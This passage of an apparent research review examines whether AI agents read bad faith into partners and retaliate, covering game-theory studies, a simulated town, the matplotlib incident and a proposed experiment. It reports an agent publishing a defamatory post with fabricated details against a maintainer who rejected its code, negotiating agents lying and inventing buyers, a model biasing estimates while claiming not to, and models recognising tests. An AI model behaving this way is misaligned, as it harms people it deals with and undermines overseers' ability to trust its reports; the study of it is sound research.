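| GPT-5 | 22 | 1 | 23 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 13 | 2 | 31 | 8 |
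| Qwen3-4B | 29 | 4 | 29 | 3 |

The facts were identical each time, so only the model's role could explain a consistent bias in one direction. GPT-5.1 looks nearly impartial in the cases with a user, mainly because it blamed the agent 94 times out of 100 from both positions. When the other party was also an agent, it was much more willing to excuse itself. A model that takes the blame when dealing with people may therefore be less forgiving toward B's agent than toward B.

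Li and colleagues trained a small model to state the explanation that its role suggested, argue the opposite and then decide from the evidence. On financial questions, this cut the self-excusing pattern to 5 per cent, compared with 14 to 25 per cent for three larger models without the training. On database queries, the trained model's rate was 10.2 per cent, barely below the best larger model's 10.4 per cent. The training also relied on cases where the researchers knew the true cause of the failure, and nobody could give a similar answer about whether a 70/30 or 50/50 split is fair.

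Other experiments with models as parties found less favouritism. In *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026), 764 people and 800 agents built on Llama 3.3 made decisions in pairs and divided credit for good outcomes and blame for bad ones. The agents favoured themselves less than the people did, though they chose the exact midpoint of the scale 74 per cent of the time. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when models divided resources among several recipients, including themselves, they sometimes favoured themselves and sometimes gave up part of their own share.

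Apparent favouritism can have another cause. In *Audit Without Verification* (2026), agents in a chain of companies seemed much worse at tracing a fault to their own company than to someone else's. The agents' positions in the chain accounted for the whole difference.

All these experiments measured blame, credit or shares, not the motives that models attribute to others. A model can blame another agent for a failed task without implying that the agent meant to fail, or take a larger share without explaining why its partner wanted more. In the missing experiment, researchers would give a model a stake in the outcome or a client to defend, present it with a sincere demand based on a different principle, and ask it what the other side believes.

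Such a model may well be less charitable than a bystander, because it would get one side's account first and at greater length, and might adopt it too easily. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) found that rewarding a model for good moral arguments made its verdicts firmer but also made it accept the user's framing more often, while its score on a test of moral judgement fell. If A tells such a model that B is trying to cheat, it may give A a well-argued case for punishing B, even if B is honest.

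## Do language-model agents retaliate against partners they consider unfair?

Language-model agents often stop cooperating with a partner who has let them down, and in February 2026 one agent published an attack on a programmer who had turned down its work. It is much less clear whether agents react this way because they think the other side is acting in bad faith. Researchers have usually recorded the agents' actions but not how they interpreted their partners' motives.

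### Grudges in the prisoner's dilemma

Many of the experiments use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where players choose in every round whether to cooperate or defect. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models* (Akata, Schulz and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played against a program that defected once and then cooperated. After that one defection, GPT-4 mostly kept defecting.

This looks like a grudge, but it also earned GPT-4 more points than forgiving would have. Suppose each player gets 3 points when both cooperate and a lone defector gets 5, as in Yudkowsky's example. Over nine rounds against a partner who always cooperates, a forgiving player earns 27 points and an unforgiving one earns 45. The players in the experiment also knew the number of rounds, in which case a player who cares only about points should defect in every round. GPT-4 could therefore have played this way without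 any opinion of its partner. A, by contrast, can't punish B's demand for 50 without giving up 50.

Some early models were more forgiving. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Fontana, Pierri and Aiello (2024) tested Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 against opponents that defected at different rates, and both cooperated more than people usually do.

Newer models also differ. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran tournaments between models and classic strategies, such as tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last move, and grim trigger, which defects permanently once the partner defects. Google's Gemini models exploited cooperative opponents and retaliated against defectors. OpenAI's models stayed highly cooperative and did disastrously against hostile opponents.

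*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. The models behaved more alike in competition than in cooperation, where they differed by developer and generation. A finding that one model forgives may therefore not hold for its successor.

Payne and Alloui-Cros came closest to recording how the models interpreted their partners. They analysed nearly 32,000 explanations that the models gave for their moves, and found that the models reasoned about how long the game would last and what strategy the opponent was probably following. They also showed that this reasoning affected the moves. But a model can infer that its opponent copies the last move without judging the opponent's motives, such as whether it is greedy, cautious or convinced of being in the right.

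Models can also adjust to a partner without judging its character. Singh (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, entered models in a tournament against 240 classic strategies, where the models did about as well as the best strategies. In separate experiments, the models detected when an opponent switched strategy and responded within a few rounds. An agent must be able to detect and respond to such changes in order to forgive a partner who has started cooperating again, but it could have this ability and still not forgive.

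*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, a study by Cuhel, Za and Panos presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven frontier models. The models differed markedly in how readily they forgave and exploited their partners. Some that seemed to treat copies of themselves specially cooperated just as much with a stranger whose choices were likely to match their own. What they expected the partner to do evidently mattered more than who the partner was.

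Cuhel and colleagues could also predict, on average, about half of the variation in a model's behaviour in new scenarios from its behaviour in five to ten others. Much of a model's apparent response to a particular partner may therefore reflect a general tendency of the model.

The prisoner's dilemma leaves out the problem that A and B have. Both players know which move counts as cooperation, and a player who defects can't claim to have followed a different principle of fairness.

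### Refusing a low offer

The ultimatum game is closer to a dispute over shares. In *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025) told each language-model agent to be greedy, fair or selfless, then had the agents divide $10. They ran 2,700 games with six models, including GPT-4o and o3-mini.

Two fair agents always reached a deal, nearly always in the first round. Two greedy agents reached a deal in 93.7 per cent of games. Greedy proposers ended up with 60 to 64 per cent of the money on average, although Yadav and colleagues had expected at least 70. The researchers suspect that training models to be cooperative makes it hard for them to be thoroughly greedy.

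These refusals are weak evidence about whether agents retaliate, because an agent that refused an offer usually lost nothing. The game went on to another round, and both agents got nothing only if they had not agreed after five rounds. Most refusals were therefore closer to haggling than to A's decision to turn down 50.

In some versions of the game, the agents wrote down what they thought their partner believed, wanted and intended. Yadav and colleagues checked whether samples of this reasoning were consistent with the agent's decision and the attitude they had assigned to it, but they did not count how often an agent blamed a low offer on greed instead of a different idea of fairness. No proposer made a low offer because it sincerely believed the responder deserved less. A responder who attributed a greedy proposer's offer to greed would have been right, so the experiment could not show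 whether agents mistake sincere disagreement about fairness for greed, as naive realism encourages.

### Agents that give way

Models readily made concessions in other bargaining experiments. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), players in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. The 216 human participants played only against other people, and the models (GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro) played only against copies of themselves.

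The models offered generous trades and accepted most of the offers they received. People proposed trades that looked fairer, but their partners rejected them more often. In the medium-difficulty version, the models could still match the human groups, capturing 62 per cent of the possible gains compared with 59 per cent. No model played against a human, so the experiment doesn't show how a model would respond to a stubborn person.

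An agent can also understand its partner quite well and make little use of that knowledge. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two agents negotiated the sale of a car, including its price, delivery date, warranty and seven other terms. In some negotiations, one or both agents received a ranked list of the other's priorities.

In their written reasoning, informed agents using Qwen3, the study's main model, identified their partner's priorities correctly and early. But when only the seller was informed, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither was. The seller often just gave the buyer what the buyer wanted. Requiring agents to name something they wanted in return for each concession did not make the final deals more efficient.

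Cosentino and colleagues measured beliefs about preferences, not about motives. If agents treat beliefs about motives in the same way, A's agent could conclude that B is a cheat and still accept a 50/50 split. Researchers can't tell whether an agent suspects its partner from whether it accepts or refuses an offer.

### Threats to resources and threats to values

A simulation of a small town provides better evidence that beliefs about others can make agents hostile. In *Realistic threat perception drives intergroup conflict*, Abdurahman, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) gave 25 agents personalities, jobs and homes, and randomly divided them into two groups that had no history with each other. The agents then spent three simulated days making plans, moving around and talking.

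Abdurahman and colleagues controlled whether the agents felt threatened by the other group by repeatedly inserting statements into the agents' perceptions and memories. Some agents felt that the other group threatened their safety and resources, some that it threatened their values and traditions, some both and some neither. The researchers ran each version ten times. A separate language model classified which of the more than 500,000 recorded actions were hostile, and these could include verbal abuse as well as violence.

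The table shows the estimated effects of the two kinds of threat. The numbers are comparable across a row but not between rows.

| Effect on | Threat to safety and resources | Threat to values and traditions |
|---|---|---|
| Hostile acts | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Hateful language | 0.98 | 0.46 |
| Favouritism towards one's own group | 0.28 | 0.39 |
| Hostile acts, leaving out the route through favouritism | 0.17 | 0.00 |

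Threats to resources raised hostility partly through a direct effect. Threats to values affected hostile acts almost entirely by making agents favour their own group. When agents already perceived a threat to their resources, adding a threat to their values made almost no difference to their hostility.

One agent in the simulation told another that "Group B won't listen to reason; they'll only understand force." The researchers had inserted statements about threats but none about whether the other group would listen, so the model apparently produced this judgement itself. The judgement closely resembles the reasoning in Kennedy and Pronin's conflict spiral. But hateful language in one hour did not predict hostile acts in the next.

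Hostile acts in the town peaked early and then declined rather than growing into a feud, even though the researchers kept inserting the statements. Hostility in one hour only slightly increased hostility in the next. Peaceful contact between the groups, which the researchers had not arranged, predicted less hostility afterwards.

Abdurahman and colleagues also recorded the model's activations while it wrote hostile and non-hostile responses to the same kinds of encounter. They subtracted the average for the non-hostile responses from the average for the hostile ones to get a pattern associated with hostility. They then steered the model by adding this pattern to its activations, or subtracting it, while it responded to 20 new encounters.

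On a scale from 1 to 5, the responses scored 1.63 for hostility without steering, 1.40 with the pattern subtracted and 4.44 with it added. Adding the patterns associated with threats to values and threats to resources also increased hostility, but far less. The effect was slightly larger for threats to values, the reverse of the order in the town. An internal state that can produce hostility in a single encounter may therefore have less influence over several days of ordinary activity.

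A fairness dispute is more like a threat to values than the other kind of threat. B is rejecting A's principle for how partners should divide what they earn, but isn't endangering A's safety or taking anything A already has. The simulation suggests that rejecting the principle would by itself provoke only limited hostility, mainly by making A identify more with people who share it.

But A also stands to lose 20, and may see B's demand as an attempt to take it. Attributing bad faith to B could therefore lead A to treat a disagreement about values as a threat to resources, which provoked more hostility than value disagreements did in the simulation. Nobody has tested this. The researchers told the agents in the town to be suspicious, so the agents never had to work out what the other group wanted. The simulation therefore shows what can follow from a hostile belief, but not how an agent would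 come to hold one.

Abdurahman and colleagues also used an unusually permissive model, Mistral Small, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 had suppressed all hostility or refused to produce it in early tests. Agents built on more restrained models might hold the same beliefs but behave politely.

### The matplotlib incident

Outside the laboratory, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun publicly gave its reasons for attacking Scott Shambaugh, who describes the episode in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh is a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing charts. The project had been receiving many poor contributions from coding agents, so it required any new code to come with a human who could show that they understood it.

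In February 2026 the agent proposed a small change to make the library faster. According to Willison (2026), it was responding to a task labelled "Good first issue", which software projects use for work suited to newcomers. Shambaugh rejected the change under the project's policy. The agent then published a post of about 1,100 words accusing him of prejudice, hypocrisy and fear of competition. It had searched his past contributions for evidence and got some of the details wrong. "It's insecurity, plain and simple," the agent wrote, adding that he was trying to protect "his little fiefdom".

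The two sides followed different principles. The agent argued in its post that projects should judge code on its merits, whoever wrote it. The maintainers wanted a person to answer for each contribution, and one reader of Shambaugh's blog pointed out that they had left this task open for new contributors to learn from. Both principles are defensible. Shambaugh could have rejected good code for the reason he gave, without feeling threatened by it, but the agent did not allow for this in its post.

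The agent's accusations mix claims of bias with claims of bad faith. Prejudice and insecurity can distort a sincere judgement, while a hypocrite protecting a fiefdom may know that the official reason is a pretext. In a second post, the agent listed lessons from the episode, including "Fight back". It later apologized.

The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run agents on their own computers with little supervision. Its operator came forward anonymously about a week later and called the project a social experiment. In the statement that Shambaugh published, the operator denied ordering the attack or reading the post beforehand, and described giving the agent very short replies, such as "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also wrote "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests that a "not" is missing.

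Shambaugh considered three explanations and put rough odds on them:

| Who was behind the post | Shambaugh's odds | Some of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, without orders to attack | 75% | It researched and wrote the posts faster than a person could have, and the post contained obvious fabrications |
| The operator, who directed or approved the attack | 20% | The operator is anonymous, could message the agent at any time and left it running for six days afterwards |
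| A person pretending to be an agent | 5% | No agent was known to have done anything like this before |

Activity records also suggest that software was doing the work. Shambaugh found that the account was active day and night for 59 hours, and that the post appeared 8 hours in. But continuous activity can't show whether the operator told the agent to retaliate. In *It's probably a bit much to say this AI agent cyberbullied*, Gizmodo considered some of the reactions credulous.

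We also don't know which model wrote the post. According to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, the operator switched between several models from different companies. The incident is therefore good evidence that an agent can write and publish an accusation of bad faith, but weak evidence about how any particular model behaves.

### Why might an agent retaliate?

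An agent that retaliates may be copying a familiar strategy, following instructions, playing a role, or responding to a motive it has inferred. These causes can also combine, as when a role makes an agent quicker to see an insult.

Copying is enough to explain much of the play in the prisoner's dilemma. GPT-4's unforgiving play resembles grim trigger, a strategy that appears in many texts about game theory. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) asked models to write complete strategies for the game instead of choosing one move at a time. A model that writes a rule to defect after any defection has chosen retaliation before there is a partner to suspect. The matplotlib post may also have followed a familiar pattern, since a commenter on Shambaugh's blog thought it was a generic "callout" post adapted to the situation.

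Instructions affect how models behave, but the effects are hard to predict. Willis and colleagues found that instructing a model to show a particular disposition biased the strategies it wrote, and that the prompt's format affected whether aggressive or cooperative strategies did better. Cuhel and colleagues found that the same instruction to be "rational" had opposite effects on different models.

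MJ Rathbun's personality file included "Don't stand down" and "Call things out" and described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It also contained a rule against being an "asshole". The agent could edit the file, and the operator did not know when some of the combative lines had appeared. Those lines help to explain why the agent fought back, but the file did not mention maintainers who feel threatened by AI. The agent must have got that idea elsewhere, perhaps from arguments it had read online or from its training.

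A role can make an agent more aggressive even if its partner has done nothing to provoke it. In *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared negotiations in which one agent could talk to a simulated user with negotiations in which it had only a written description of what the user wanted. Across 11,200 runs with eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, agents that could talk to the user bargained more aggressively and earned 13.7 per cent more on average.

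They also misbehaved towards the other side about twice as often, for example by making false statements or threatening to go to buyers who did not exist. The misconduct persisted when the user sent only neutral messages such as "I'll leave it to you", but the extra earnings disappeared. The game's rules and the other side's interests were the same in both conditions, so a change in the partner's motives can't explain the difference.

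This gives A's agent some reason for caution. If B's agent bluffs by inventing a deadline, B may know nothing about it and may sincerely believe in equal shares. A's agent would then be wrong to treat the bluff as evidence about B's character.

The matplotlib post is the clearest sign that an agent might retaliate because of an inferred motive, since it attributes the rejection to Shambaugh's supposed insecurity. But the agent may have decided to attack Shambaugh first and then come up with the motive as part of the attack, as people sometimes do. The accusation is also less charitable than models' usual interpretations of whistleblowers, though those models had not just had their own work rejected.

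The town simulation also supports this explanation, because agents became more hostile when they were given a belief about the other group. A belief they inferred themselves could well have the same effect, but in the negotiations over the car, agents sometimes formed an accurate view of their partner and then acted as if they hadn't.

What B could do about it depends on which explanation is right. If A's agent has inferred that B is greedy, B might change the agent's behaviour by explaining why partners should share equally. This wouldn't affect an agent that defects after every defection, or one told never to back down. MJ Rathbun apologised after Shambaugh explained the project's norms to it, but its operator had also told it to "act more professional" after the criticism began, so the apology doesn't show whether Shambaugh's explanation changed its behaviour.

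## How could bad-faith attribution be tested in AI agents?

Researchers could give an agent the same bad deal many times and change only what it knows about its partner. If the agent then responds differently, the deal alone can't be the reason. This proposed experiment combines existing methods, and nobody appears to have run it. It uses the dispute over the 100, with the agent in A's place.

### One demand, four partners

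The agent and its partner, B, process 100 invoices for a joint payment of 100 points. The agent does 70 and B does 30. B then asks for 50 points, so the agent is in a dispute of its own rather than reading about someone else's. B gets the 50 points whatever the agent replies, and the agent then decides whether to pay to punish B. The rules don't let the agent block the demand because a refusal meant as haggling can look just like punishment.

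The demand has the same wording every time. Before it arrives, the agent sees one of four records of similar length:

- The principled partner has told the agent that partners should share equally. On an earlier job B did 70 per cent of the work and still took only 50.
- The poser has told the agent the same thing, but has written to a friend that 70/30 would be fair and that calling 50/50 fair should bring in more money.
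- The random device sets the demand by computer, as in Blount's experiment, and B can't change it.
- The silent partner gives no reason, and the record covers something irrelevant, such as B's working hours.

Earlier studies of intentions compared a person with a chance device. The principled partner is a further case, someone who deliberately asks for 50 but whose past behaviour makes greed a poor explanation.

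### What to measure

For punishment, the researchers could borrow a rule from *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), in which a model can remove 30 points from its partner and pays 1 point for every 5 it removes. Here the agent would pay 6 and finish with 44 points to B's 20, a 69/31 split that is almost exactly in proportion to their work. An agent could therefore punish B just to correct the split, whatever it thought of B, so the experiment needs the random device for comparison. The price could also vary, as in *Outraged AI* (2025), where punishing costs between 0 and 9 of the punisher's 10 points.

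After choosing, the agent explains in its own words why B asked for 50. It rates a list of motives afterwards, so that the list can't influence the explanation. The twelve statements that Wu and Shi used don't cover whether the person believes their own claim, so the list also needs "B believes that equal shares are fair" and "B's stake in the money has influenced what B believes". An agent that agrees with both is attributing bias, while one that rejects the first and rates self-interest highly is attributing bad faith. These questions don't apply when a computer sets the demand.

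In some runs the questions should come before the choice, to check whether thinking about motives changes how likely an agent is to punish. *Outraged AI* has a similar check, with versions that leave out the question about emotions or replace it with a maths question.

The researchers would also collect the agent's written reasoning, where the developer makes it available. *Propensity Inference* (2026) restricted part of its analysis because many models' reasoning was unavailable or came only as a summary.

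The last measure is cooperation in a later, unrelated task. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* supplies a task in which the agent and B start with 100 points each, and each can give the other 50, which the experimenters double. In one version, the agent doesn't know whether B will give. In the other, B has already given, so the agent can't lose by trusting B. If the agent still withholds more often from a silent partner than from a principled one, fear of exploitation doesn't explain the difference.

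This task might be uninformative for some models. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026), most models contributed roughly their fair share to a group effort to avert a loss, even when there was no risk of the loss. An agent that always gives would appear to hold no grudge against B, regardless of what it thought of B, so the researchers should first check that its giving varies.

### What each explanation predicts

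The table shows how often an agent should pay to punish if a single explanation accounts for its behaviour.

| Explanation | Principled partner | Poser | Random device | Silent partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It dislikes the outcome | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| It enforces its own principle | Often | Often | Rarely | Often |
| It is reasonably cautious | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
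| It assumes bad faith | Rarely | Often | Rarely | Often |

The random device shows how much the agent dislikes the outcome itself. The principled partner shows whether the agent punishes people for following a different principle. Some of the trained agents in the coin game did this without any view about their partners' honesty. The silent partner separates caution from bad-faith attribution. A cautious agent might withhold its 50 points from a silent partner who could exploit it, but wouldn't give up points to punish them.

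An agent so sure of its own view that it dismisses B's record would punish the principled partner too, so its behavior would look like that of an agent enforcing a principle. Researchers would have to use the agent's explanations and motive ratings to distinguish the two.

Real agents will probably show a mixture. Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent punishes in 10 per cent of runs with the random device, 20 per cent with the principled partner, 60 per cent with the poser and 50 per cent with the silent partner. Compared with the rate for a sincere demand, the punishment rate is then 40 points higher for known dishonesty and 30 points higher for silence. The agent treats a partner who gives no reason much more like a proven cheat than like an honest person.

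This doesn't yet show that the agent is wrong, since many silent partners might be cheats. In a further version, the researchers could tell the agent that 80 of 100 earlier partners who asked for 50 without explanation had privately called equal shares fair before they knew who would do more work. The probability that this partner is only pretending to find equal shares fair is then at most about 0.2, because some of the other 20 may have sincerely come to believe it later. An agent that estimates the probability at 0.7 is making a mistake. Punishing the partner would not by itself prove a mistake, because an agent that cares a lot about deterrence might punish even at 0.2.

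### Does the suspicion cause the punishment?

An agent might decide to punish its partner first and attribute a bad motive to it afterwards. To test this, the researchers could show the agent evidence of sincerity in half of the runs with a silent partner, after the demand but before the agent chooses. The evidence could be a record of B sharing equally even when this lowered B's own payoff. If suspicion causes punishment, the evidence should reduce both.

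Punishment could also fall because B's record of equal sharing makes B more likeable. To test this, a second group of runs should include something pleasant but irrelevant to B's honesty, such as B having helped a colleague with a computer problem. The researchers should also include the record of equal sharing in runs where the random device sets the demand. B's sincerity doesn't matter when the demand is random, so if the record reduces punishment just as much in those runs, it is doing so for some reason other than making B seem sincere.

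With an open model, the researchers can compare the agent's statements with its activations. The linear probes described earlier would need new training texts, because a selfish person may still believe a claim. Each pair of texts could show the same person making the same claim and differ only in a sentence saying whether the person believes it. The researchers would apply the new probe just before the agent decides whether to punish. If the reading for insincerity is high and the agent punishes but writes that B is probably sincere, it may be acting on a suspicion that it doesn't report. If the reading is low and the agent still punishes, a rule or a role is a more likely cause.

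Researchers could also push the agent's activations toward seeing B as insincere and check whether punishment rises. But a push toward one bad motive can raise others, as it did for Wu and Shi, so a rise in punishment might reflect general ill will rather than a belief that B is lying. Random pushes of the same size are an obvious control, but in Wu and Shi's experiment they destroyed the model's output. Pushing toward an unrelated trait, such as B being in a hurry, might make a better comparison.

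### The Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire

Psychologists already have a widely used test of how readily people see hostility in others, the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire. *Automated scoring of the Ambiguous Intentions Hostility Questionnaire* (Lyu, Combs and colleagues, 2025) describes a version with 15 short stories in which something unpleasant happens to the respondent. The other person acts on purpose in five stories, by accident in five, and with unclear intentions in five. In one story, the respondent walks past a group of teenagers and hears them laugh.

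Respondents first write in their own words why the person did it. They then rate how deliberate the act was, how angry they would feel and how much they would blame the person. Finally, they describe how they would respond. Trained raters score the two written answers from 1 to 5. The last column of the table is a suggestion for adapting the second scale to agents.

| Score | Why the person did it | What the respondent would do | Possible equivalent for an agent |
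|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | By accident | Nothing | Accepts the split |
| 2 | No example given | Ask why | Asks B for a reason |
| 3 | On purpose to some degree, but not to cause harm | Tell the person not to do it again | Objects |
| 4 | No example given | Yell | Accuses or threatens B |
| 5 | On purpose, to cause harm | Retaliate physically | Pays to harm B |

Scoring by hand is slow, so Lyu and colleagues tried language models. They trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on human scores of answers from 84 adults and tested it on answers from another 86. Half of the 170 adults had a traumatic brain injury, which can make people quicker to see hostility. The model's scores correlated with the average of two raters' scores at 0.93 for hostility and 0.96 for aggression, while the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.88 and 0.93. The model isn't necessarily better than a trained rater, because the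 average of two raters is less noisy than either alone.

The trained model did worse on answers from a separate group of students. For aggression in the unclear stories, the correlation was only 0.54, compared with 0.78 between the human raters. Unclear intentions matter most in the case of the silent partner. These correlations are also based on each person's average score over several stories, while the experiment with B would need accurate scores for single answers.

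Researchers would have to replace the questionnaire's stories before using it on agents. Instead of walking past teenagers, the agent could have its file overwritten by another agent, or the other agent could miss a deadline. Researchers would also have to add a question about whether the agent thinks B believes the claim. On the hostility scale, a sincere B, a biased B and a greedy B would all score about 3, because each asked for 50 on purpose, provided that none of them wanted to hurt A.

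Most of the questionnaire's scores are not very stable even when people retake it, and it doesn't distinguish patients from healthy people very well, according to the *European Psychiatric Association guidance on assessment of cognitive impairment in schizophrenia*. Stability is easier to check with an agent, because researchers can give it the questionnaire hundreds of times in fresh conversations. *Study Protocol*, a plan for evaluating such tests in Japan, drops the answers that need human raters and adds more self-ratings. That would be a poor choice for agents, because their descriptions of themselves are a weak guide to what they do.

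If a language model scores an agent's explanations, people should check a sample of the scores, because the model could share the agent's idea of what sounds reasonable. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) compared models' descriptions of themselves with ratings of their actual answers. For responsiveness, roughly how well a model adapts to and engages with a request, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but only 0.18 with ratings by people. With 25 models, the difference is only suggestive.

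### When charitable answers don't match actions

Contreras found that models' self-descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.09 with people's ratings of their behaviour across five traits. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) also found that self-reports poorly predicted behaviour in 25 models, even when the scenarios closely matched the statements the models had agreed with. An agent's claim that it gives partners the benefit of the doubt is therefore weak evidence that it does.

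Written reasoning can mislead in the same way. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for accurate estimates of odd quantities, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt described a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold. In one run, the good cause would benefit if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 started at 54 million and lowered its estimate to 36 million, while writing that it was ignoring the bet.

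A single run could not have proved the bias, because 36 million could be an honest estimate. Betley and colleagues found it by reversing which side helped the good cause and comparing many answers. The four partners allow the same kind of comparison. If an agent always writes that B is probably sincere but punishes silent partners as often as posers, its punishment rates are better evidence of bad-faith attribution than its written reasoning.

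### When the agent recognises a test

A points game with a partner called B looks a lot like an experiment, so an AI agent might recognise it as a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Given one of each, a model would pick out the test 76 to 89 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by guessing. They asked the models directly, so the result doesn't show whether models notice tests unprompted or act on what they notice.

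An agent's failure to mention that it is being tested is weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found a signal in the activations of six open models that separated test prompts from ordinary ones. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign of awareness, and the internal signal was barely related to which answers did. It is therefore only mildly reassuring that, in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026), 11 of 15 models mentioned being tested less than 5 per cent of the time in every condition.

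Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. When Betley and colleagues told models that a prompt was an evaluation, the bias in their estimates fell on average. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models that said they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise found only a weak link between detecting a test and behaving differently, though it examined behaviour in depth in just one model.

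An agent that recognises that the game is a test could treat B more kindly than it would in real use, to look good. It could also be harsher, because the points are worthless and nobody gets hurt. The researchers could make the points matter by letting the agent spend them on computing time it needs for its next job. They could also tell some agents that the dispute is a test and see whether the differences between the four partners change.

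### When the wording decides the result

Small changes in wording can have larger effects than the one being tested. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) presented the same incentives to two models as a story, an academic mechanism and bare payoffs. Wording had the largest effect of any factor it tested, but ten games per condition are too few to estimate the size of that effect. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action* (2026), rewording one line could shift a model from largely ignoring a suggested contribution to following it closely.

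*Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that models cooperate about 31 percentage points more when the prompt describes friends sharing than when it describes business, even with identical payoffs. The estimate is rough because it comes from reconstructing published results, not from new games. But it suggests that calling B a "friend", a "partner" or a "counterparty" could by itself change how often an agent punishes.

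The four records differ in content, so their wording can't be identical. The poser's private message is also likely to sound nastier than the rest, and an agent might react to its tone. Several people should therefore write versions of each record, including one in which the poser is perfectly polite, and a result should count only if it holds across most versions.

### When hostility is part of the job

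An agent that works for A may punish B because it thinks A would want that. Many people would accept this. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026), participants did not think it any less appropriate for a model to reject an offer on someone's behalf than for the person to reject it themselves.

A role can also affect how an agent interprets its partner's behavior. In one of the games run by Yadav and colleagues, a model instructed to be greedy received a proposal that gave the proposer $8 and the model $2. It interpreted this as a high opening bid from someone who planned to negotiate down. The proposer was greedy too, so the model may have been right, but an agent with that role might interpret a sincere offer the same way.

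Researchers should therefore start with an agent that keeps its own points, then add a client who asks only for a fair deal, one who tells it to be tough, and one who tells it that B is a cheat. If the instruction to be tough raises punishment equally for all four partners, including the one whose demand a computer set, the agent is probably just playing a tough negotiator. If it raises punishment mainly for the silent partner, it has probably made the agent more suspicious. The accusation is the hardest test when B is the principled partner, because the agent must then choose between believing its client and trusting B's record of sharing equally to its own disadvantage.
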